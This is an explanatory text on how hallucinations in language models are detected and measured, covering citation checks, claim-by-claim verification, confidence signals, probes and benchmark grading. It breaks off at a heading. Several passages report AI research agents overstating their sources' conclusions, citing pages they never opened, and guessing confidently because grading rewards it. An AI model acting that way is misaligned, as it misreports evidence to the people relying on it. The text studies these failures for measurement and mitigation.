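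The ratio of 4.5 is evidence, but it doesn't settle whether any one paper is trustworthy. Because most manuscripts pass moderation, nearly four in five hallucinated references were in accepted ones. Inexperience may also explain part of the link between hallucinated references and rejection. On arXiv, papers with hallucinated references had last authors who had published 62% less before 2023 than those of comparable papers, and a beginner may be more likely both to overlook a fake reference and to submit a manuscript that moderators reject. Moderation also doesn't test whether the findings are true.

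An invented reference may also be a reason to trust the paper's other references less. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, both the invented and the valid references favored prominent researchers. This suggests that authors took some of the valid references from a model too, and they may not have read those works.

None of these studies compared the accuracy of findings in papers with and without invented references. When a model writes a text, its references are probably less accurate than the rest, because a little-known paper's title and authors are arbitrary details, like birthdays. In the fertility review that Safrai and Orwig checked, most of the references had errors but few of the statements did. A research paper's own experiments or proofs may not depend on the faulty reference. A claim supported only by an invented work is unsupported, though it may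 still be true.

Jessica argues that it shouldn't matter how likely the findings are to be correct. Authors cite earlier work as evidence, so a conference should treat an invented reference like invented experimental results, even if the mistake was accidental. Otherwise authors will keep risking unchecked output. Ansari adds that readers waste time looking for nonexistent works, and that false references credit real researchers with papers they never wrote. These are good reasons for a strict rule like ACL's, but they don't show that the rejected papers were wrong.

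Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties for fake references, because a fake reference alone doesn't show how it got into the paper. They would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submitting. If every author had one, a fake reference in a submitted paper would be a clearer sign of carelessness than it is now.

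## Checking claims against sources

Checking whether a real reference supports the sentence it follows requires comparing that sentence with the source. Software can do this for about a dollar a claim, or for far less with more mistakes.

### Three questions about a citation

Chatbots with web search mostly cite web pages. A reader can check, in order of increasing difficulty, whether the link opens, whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supports the claim.

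A program can check whether a cited link opens at almost no cost. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems of 2025. Some were research agents, in which a language model runs many searches and writes a report with citations. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open. For 3–13% of the links, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy either, so the model had probably made up the address, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1% by their main measure.

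Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, asked all three questions about reports by 14 models. A program paired each sentence with the page cited for it, and an AI grader judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
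|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims that cited them. For three open-source models, that range was 24–51%, and these models often failed to produce a report with citations.

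Checking that a link works or that its page is on topic is therefore a poor substitute for checking that the page supports the claim. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, so a working link has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Even if every page that supported its claim was on topic, 88% of the pages that didn't must have been on topic too, so an on-topic page has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.14. The same calculation gives at most 1.6 for any of the 11 models.

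Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims with support, GPT-5.4 | Claims with support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this from three open-source research systems in which several models pass text to one another. In two of the systems, models that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% and 15% of sentences. In the third, Nvidia's AI-Q, a model that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The systems use different models, though,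 so the number of documents may not be the only cause.

The support figures in *Cited but Not Verified* call for some caution. Its authors work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy, and relied on an AI grader. They reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements but don't report how often they agreed with it. The grader failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so one link might have to support several sentences that the model never meant it to cover. If models write longer passages after more searching, this rule could explain part of the decline. The developers have since replaced the models tested.

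### Why another benchmark found more support

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found much more support a year earlier, with older models. Four research agents scored between 78% and 90%, and two Claude models with web search reached 94%, although two of Perplexity's models scored only 39% and 49%. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this benchmark, and models are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two groups measured support.

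Du and colleagues had a model pick out statements together with the links cited for them, so a link had to support only the statements matched with it. They also averaged over reports, so a report with three citations counted as much as one with a hundred. Their AI grader judged whether a page gave enough evidence. On a sample of 100 citations, it agreed with people on 96% of the ones they judged supported and 92% of the ones they judged unsupported. Errors at these rates would change a score of 80% by only about two points, so grader errors probably don't explain the high scores.

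Definitions can make a larger difference. On the same set of questions, Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q 88% for citation precision and 65% for citation recall. Recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that have at least one supporting source, so a sentence that needs a citation but has none fails. Precision covers only the citations given, and graders may apply it generously. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for instance, tells its grader to count a citation as relevant if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. Under that rule, a citation for a sentence about a trial with 2,000 patients could pass even if the source gives the number as 200.

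An unsupported claim also isn't necessarily false. Hirsch and colleagues classified only about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports as hallucinations. In most of the others, the notes the model had received contained the information, but the citation was missing or incomplete. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page. A reader can't verify such claims from the report, but they may well be correct.

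### Verifying a text claim by claim

A citation check skips sentences that have no citation, and it treats a sentence with one wrong detail the same as one that is entirely wrong. Claim verification avoids both problems by splitting the text into single claims and looking for evidence on each.

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911. She died in Paris in 1934." A language model first splits this into six claims, two from each sentence, and replaces "she" with the name so that each claim makes sense on its own. The software then searches for evidence. For the place of death, it might find a passage saying that Curie died in a sanatorium in Passy, in the French Alps. Next, a model compares each claim with its evidence. It should reject "Marie Curie died in Paris", but a careless grader might accept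 it, because Passy is also the name of a district of Paris. The last step is to add up the verdicts:

score = claims that the evidence supports ÷ all claims

The paragraph scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. Scoring whole sentences instead would give 67%, and scoring the paragraph as a single unit would give zero.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this score and tested it on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the evidence. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity's search-based chatbot scored 71%. Human checkers cost about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. Perplexity gave citations in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.96, so a citation did not help distinguish the two.

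Min and colleagues then automated the process and found that retrieving evidence was essential. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies without source passages, it rated 90% of the claims as true. With passages from Wikipedia, the figure fell to 65%, closer to the 58% that human raters found. The best automatic versions came within two points of the human scores, but only on average over many biographies. Some of their errors on individual claims cancel out in an average, so a close match doesn't mean they can reliably identify which claims are wrong.

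The score also weights every claim equally, so a wrong birthplace counts as much as a wrong dose. It doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography with very little information can score 100%.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluLens* (2025), this suits texts that evaluators want to check against the most current information. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer and that its verdicts matched those of human raters on 72% of claims.

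MiniCheck and HHEM are small models trained only to estimate whether a given passage supports a given sentence. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes them as matching large models at this task for a fraction of the cost. They can run on a laptop, but someone has to give them the right passage.

### DeepFact and the limits of older checkers

These methods work best on simple facts such as dates and places. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 621 sentences from research reports, which are harder to verify. The best of four older pipelines, FIRE, judged 58.5% of the sentences correctly, and SAFE judged 55.9% correctly. The published figures imply that about 61% of the sentences were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have beaten all four.

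The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, got 83.4% right with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1. It uses the whole report as context for the sentence, searches for relevant documents and summarizes them. It then generates follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient.

The shares of unsupported claims that passed, and the likelihood ratios, can be worked out from the other results that Huang and colleagues report:

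| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims that pass | Unsupported claims that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2.0 | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 99% | 78% | 1.3 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76% | 89% | 44% | 2.0 | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83% | 88% | 23% | 3.8 | $1.16 |

SAFE is less accurate overall than GPT-Researcher, a general research agent used here as a checker, but a pass from SAFE is more informative. SAFE's main weakness is false alarms, since it rejected 59% of the supported claims. DeepFact-Eval is clearly better than both, but checking a report with 100 claims would cost $116, or $21 if the claims were checked in groups of ten.

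The test may favor DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because Huang and colleagues used it to help revise the answer key. In each of three rounds, experts settled disagreements between the existing answers and a checker, which was DeepFact-Eval in two of the rounds. DeepFact-Eval also did well on two older collections of claims, agreeing with the existing labels 85% and 82% of the time.

Human experts found the task hard too. Researchers judged sentences from reports in fields where they had published, including 143 sentences for which Huang and colleagues had established the answers beforehand. The experts got only 60.8% of the 143 right. Since 120 of them contained a planted error, the experts seem to have missed at least a quarter of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they had also examined the arguments of three successive AI checkers. Experts may therefore do much better when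 they evaluate a checker's evidence than when they work without it.

### How checkers go wrong

SAFE raises false alarms largely because it reads short extracts from search results. The evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a document, with the method in one place and the result in another. If no single extract states the claim, this kind of checker tends to label it "unsupported".

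GPT-Researcher had the opposite problem, accepting 78% of the unsupported claims. Huang and colleagues attribute this to it counting sources that merely discuss the same topic as support. Some graders also favor longer or more polished text, which could make the problem worse.

Checking a claim against its source can also fail because the source is wrong. *FActScore* examined 30 errors by Perplexity and traced one to a Wikipedia article that contradicted itself. The article's table listed one award for the director of the film *Kick*, while its text mentioned several and cited a news article that didn't support this. In research, the cited paper may be outdated or disputed, or a model may have picked it because it fits the conclusion. A checker that reads only the cited source will miss these problems. DeepFact-Eval searches more widely, but it then has to determine which sources are reliable.

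Another common error is leaving out qualifications. A study may find that a method works under certain conditions, and a report citing it may say only that the method works. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured how often this happens in the main conclusions of reports by seven recent systems. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and counterevidence. A grader then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

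Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on each of four question sets, where a material overstatement is a score of 3 or more. The range was 25–27% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. One report said a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a model on data that differ between institutions. The evidence shows that the technique reduces the problem, but the problem still gets worse as the data become more varied. A checker that looks for a source that supports the claim would easily find one.

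These percentages may be too high. A person who scored 73 of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the grader's verdicts of material overstatement. But two people who scored the same conclusions gave identical scores only 58% of the time, so the right score is often debatable.

The systems may overstate their sources partly because they seldom read them. On one set of questions, GPT 5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was mostly short extracts. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone lowered the share nearly as much.

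### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers quickly judge whether to trust an unfamiliar web page by leaving it almost at once and looking up what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew call this lateral reading. In a 2017 study, they watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites.

In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two medical organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for American pediatricians, while the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look professional and list references. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. The historians often considered the two equally reliable, and most of the students preferred the College. The fact-checkers spent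 little time on the sites and soon found out who ran them. The others tended to keep reading and to judge by features such as the layout and references.

In a later field experiment with 499 high school students, Wineburg and colleagues found that classes given six lessons on lateral reading became better at judging online sources than classes taught as usual. Readers can use the method on any page a chatbot cites. It makes up for a weakness of claim verification, which usually doesn't check whether its sources are reliable.

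But searching for more information can backfire. In experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, published in *Nature*, people who were encouraged to search online about a false news article were 19% more likely to rate it as true than people who weren't. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sites, which happened more often when they searched for the article's own headline or web address. Searching for the organization behind a page, as the fact-checkers did, is less likely to lead to copies of the same claim.

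## What a model's own confidence reveals

Comparing claims with sources costs money, and someone has to find the right sources. A model's own confidence is much cheaper to obtain, because the model already computes a probability for every word piece it writes. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. But confidence reflects what the model has learned, so a model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it with high confidence.

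Researchers measure this confidence in four main ways, and only one of them is open to an ordinary chatbot user:

| Signal | What it takes | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probabilities of the word pieces in the answer | Programmers, if the model's interface returns them, and anyone who runs an open model |
| Self-evaluation | A second prompt, and the probability the model gives to "true" | The same people |
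| Stated confidence | A request for a percentage | Any user |
| Probe | The model's internal activations and a set of graded answers | The model's developer, and researchers who run an open model |

An open model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

### Token probability

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces. Since each factor is below 1, long answers get a low product even when they are right. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms:

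length-normalised log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word piece and n is the number of pieces. Some authorship detectors use perplexity, which contains the same information because it equals e raised to the negative of this average.

Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as "March 12", with a probability of 0.25 for "March" and 0.10 for "12". The average log probability is −1.84, or a typical probability of 0.16 per word. If the model writes "Her birthday is March 12" instead, the first three words might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. The average then rises to −0.77, or 0.46 per word. The date is as doubtful as before, but three predictable words have almost tripled the typical probability. Some methods therefore give more weight to the words that carry the meaning.

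A low probability also doesn't always indicate doubt about the facts. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, in which the model assigns 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". They measure the uncertainty with entropy:

entropy = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.90

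If one word had a probability of 0.9, the entropy would be about 0.4. The uncertainty matters here because the three words contradict one another. But "raise", "increase" and "lift" with the same three probabilities would also have an entropy of 0.90, even though all three describe a change in the same direction.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because the model only has to pick a letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration dropped. The models were good at comparing the given options but worse at recognizing that none of them was right.

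Training on human feedback then damaged this calibration. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning on a set of multiple-choice questions, and the calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same effect in their own models and weren't surprised, since this training pushes a model towards whichever answers earn the most reward. They largely fixed it by dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. In a choice between two options, for example, 98% becomes 83%. The same divisor worked on three different tests, but they warned that more intensive training might do damage that this kind of correction can't repair.

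*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, tests how well token probabilities separate right from wrong answers, using a score that combines the probabilities from ten or more answers to the same question. With GPT-5.4, the score's AUROC was 0.72 on finance and law questions, 0.75 on questions about a given passage and 0.81 on reading handwritten checks, but only 0.56 on summaries of financial texts in which companies or people were easy to confuse. Each set had 200 examples or fewer, so the exact values are uncertain. A score from a single answer would draw on less information.

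The main weakness of checking a model's confidence is that it misses confident errors. Pawar and colleagues looked at questions on which all the sampled answers meant the same thing. Depending on the question set, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations in this group had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer. A threshold low enough to catch those would also flag more than half of the correct answers. In Grimbly's experiments, token probabilities also worked much less well in African languages than in English.

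A reasoning model's confidence is probably harder to interpret. Its reasoning usually contains the answer before it writes the final answer, so a probability close to 1 may show little more than that the model copied the answer correctly.

Companies also restrict access to word probabilities. Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely word pieces at each position, but OpenAI's interface returned only one for GPT-5.4. A user who has only the text can run it through a different, open model and measure the text's perplexity. Pesaranghader and Li point out that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the original model's if the two have learned different facts.

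### Asking the model whether its answer is true

A second way to use token probabilities is to have the model grade its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues let a model answer a question, then put the question and answer into a new prompt with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They measured the probability the model gave to (A), which they called P(True). This score doesn't depend on how long the answer is or how many ways there are to phrase it, because the model only chooses between two letters.

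Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. But without examples, P(True) was close to 50% for most answers and poorly calibrated. Showing the model 20 graded examples from the same task improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing it several of its other answers before it judged one also helped, though less for programs and worked solutions to math problems than for short answers.

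Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. This makes sense because a model tends to produce an answer that it already rates as plausible, so a gap in its knowledge affects both the answer and the verdict. In the study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT greatly overrated the accuracy of its own biographies when it had no source passages. But it gave those verdicts in words, and a P(True) score might have ranked the claims better than a plain yes or no.

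### Percentages on request

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, and Pesaranghader and Li suggest doing so with a follow-up prompt that asks for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The model writes this number like any other text, so it need not match the probabilities the model computed for the answer.

Models like GPT-4 have lost calibration in their underlying probabilities, so asking them to state their confidence can be more informative. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for answers along with the probability that each was correct. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the underlying ones for the same answers, often with about half the calibration error. Calibration improved further when a model listed several possible answers before rating them, which a user can easily request.

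A model's stated confidence can be better calibrated on average without separating right answers from wrong ones. Miao Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and states 95% confidence for nine in ten of the right answers and eight in ten of the wrong ones. A stated 95% then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and 82% of the answers with that rating are right, compared with 80% of all answers.

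Reasoning models seem to be better than their predecessors at stating how confident they should be. In 2025, Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The researchers think this is because these models try other approaches and revise earlier steps, which lets them adjust their confidence as they work.

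Even reasoning models were poorly calibrated on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a test from early 2025, contains experts' questions from many fields and requires models to state their confidence. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models, got fewer than one in ten right, and their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. But someone who asks a chatbot an unusually hard question may face a similar problem, with no warning that the model's usual calibration no longer applies.

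Stated confidence can still do harm when it is uninformative, because readers put more trust in answers that sound certain.

### Probes

A probe skips the text and reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes each word piece. In its simplest form, it is a weighted sum:

estimated probability of an error = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h's are the activations at one position in the text, and the function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by fitting the formula to answers they have graded as right or wrong. Running the probe then takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway.

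Kadavath and colleagues tried a more thorough version of this idea. They wanted to predict from a question alone whether a model would get it right. For each training question, they had the model answer 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they labeled the question "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" ten times. They then trained an extra output on these labels and adjusted the rest of the model with it, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model as it is. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually got right from the others:

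| Test questions | Training on trivia only | Training on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to most other tasks. When scoring the last words of passages, it gave low scores to nearly everything. So this kind of detector can do well on its developers' test questions but much worse on users' questions. Broader training helped, even with math problems, which were in neither training set.

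It is hard to tell whether such a system has learned something about the model or only that some questions are difficult for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with similar abilities but different training text, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The difference was small, so general difficulty probably explains much of the result. The scores did rise when the prompt included a document that contained the answer.

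These methods give one score for a whole answer or question. For long answers, it is more useful to know which details are suspect. In 2025, Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. To get labeled examples, they had a second model with web search mark which of these details were real in long answers. On Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, while a method that compares repeated answers and needs more computation reached 0.71.

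The probes also detected wrong answers to math problems, though they weren't trained on math problems. This suggests they learned a more general sign of error or uncertainty. But they are designed to detect invented details, so they could miss a sentence that attributes a real discovery to the wrong real scientist. An AUROC of 0.90 also leaves many false alarms when invented details are rare. Results also vary widely between designs, as the OpenHalDet comparison showed for two detectors that use the same small model's internal states.

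Probes need access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't provide. A company could run a probe on its own model and highlight doubtful names for users. Outsiders can do this only with open models.

### Why models answer when they are unsure

A model could also decline to answer when its confidence is low, which would help every user without extra tools. Asking it to do this may not be enough. OpenAI's researchers told a chatbot to give a co-author's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave them three wrong dates.

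Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI blame the way developers grade models. If p is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is

expected score = p − (1 − p) × penalty for a wrong answer

while "I don't know" scores 0. Without a penalty, as in most tests, the expected score is simply p, so any guess beats declining. The researchers looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit at all for declining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

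"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper lists it as 2.

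| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues add an explicit threshold to each question. If a test hides its penalty, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no one setting is best. With an explicit threshold, a model that estimates its chances of being right well can decide correctly whether to answer at every level. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when all the others reward guessing.

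Grading is unlikely to be the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to human raters' preference for confident answers. A penalty in public tests wouldn't change those ratings.

Developers can also change the reward in training. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and rewarded them as follows:

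reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, but the same answer with 10% confidence earns only −0.01. On average, a model earns the most by giving its best answer and stating the true probability that it is right. Ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, often made calibration worse. With the new reward, calibration improved considerably and accuracy didn't suffer. The model still answers every question, but its stated confidence then tells the user which answers to check.

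### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience that rewards models for declining to answer. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument as Kalai and colleagues, but accepted that attempts that might fail are useful in tasks such as coding. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including law, health, business and software.

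The company's best-known figure from this test is the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

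The difference is large for accurate models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. For October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This makes it possible to work out the figures that it doesn't state for four models:

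| Model and reasoning effort | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of all right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 50% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 57% | 12% | 87% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on the test. It has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, so its accuracy must fall between those of the two Claude models, and it answered between 12% and 21% of all questions incorrectly.

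The last column matters most to a reader who has an answer and no time to check it. On these questions, about one in eight answers from Fable 5.2 is wrong, compared with one in 14 from Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon leaves many more questions unanswered. The test questions are hard, so all of these models should make fewer errors on everyday questions.

A model's decision to answer rather than decline can also serve as a check. Every right answer passes, and the hallucination rate is the share of all other questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by that rate. The ratio is 9 for Gemini 4 Carbon but only 1.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's decision to answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right. These ratios are somewhat too high, because a model may decline questions it would have answered correctly.

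Two models can know about the same amount but differ in how readily they guess. On the test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 39% for Grok 4.

Developers can also change the rate considerably between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October, but GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, so the rise to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra is probably real. More reasoning may also encourage guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

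The incentives are beginning to change. Under the usual grading, a model gains from answering a question whenever it has any chance of being right. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% gains from answering one more question only if its chance of being right is above about 77%.

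A low hallucination rate can reflect good judgement about what to answer or just a tendency to decline. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. A high rate doesn't prove that a model was guessing, though the company describes it that way. The count includes wrong answers that the model gave confidently because its training text contained the same mistake, and a penalty for guessing would not prevent those.

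## Asking again, and how the cheap signals compare

Reading token probabilities or activations requires access that most chatbot users don't have, but anyone can ask a question again. If a model gives five different dates for one event, at least four of them are wrong. If it gives the same date five times, the date may be correct, or the model may have learned a mistake. Checks that compare repeated answers work moderately well on small models, but they miss many errors in newer ones and take far more computation than reading token probabilities.

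### Why invented answers vary

A model picks each word piece at random according to its probabilities, so its answers vary more when it spreads the probability widely. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues explain in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) that a model concentrates probability on a few plausible word pieces when its training text supports an answer well, and spreads it out when that support is weak. Dozens of candidate dates may then share the probability, as when OpenAI's researchers got three different birthdays for one person.

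Invented answers can also change with details that shouldn't matter, such as the language of the question. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County. It correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

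How much the answers vary also depends on temperature, a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable word piece, so its answers agree whether or not they are correct. Most of the studies below use a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chatbot users get a better test by asking in a new conversation each time, because a model may repeat an answer from earlier in the same conversation.

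Suppose a model that has learned the answer to a question gives it with probability 0.95. If it hasn't learned the answer, it gives its most common answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives one of many others. Two answers then agree about 90% of the time if the model has learned the answer and 36% if it hasn't, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Five answers all agree 77% and 8% of the time, which raises the ratio to about 10.

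### SelfCheckGPT

In 2023, Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales turned this idea into a method called SelfCheckGPT. The model first answers as usual and then generates several more answers to the same question. The software compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the extra answers. One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small program that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another:

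sentence score = average probability, over the extra answers, that they contradict the sentence

Suppose the first answer is "The bridge opened in 1912." Of five extra answers, three also give 1912, one gives 1913 and one gives 1921. The NLI model might assign contradiction probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 to the three that agree and 0.96 and 0.94 to the other two, for an average of 0.40. If all five gave 1912, the average would be close to 0.

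Other versions replace the NLI model with a measure of sentence similarity, or count how often the words of the first answer occur in the others. Since the method scores each sentence, it can point to the doubtful part of a longer text. To get one score for the whole answer, users have to combine the sentence scores, for example by taking the highest.

### Semantic entropy

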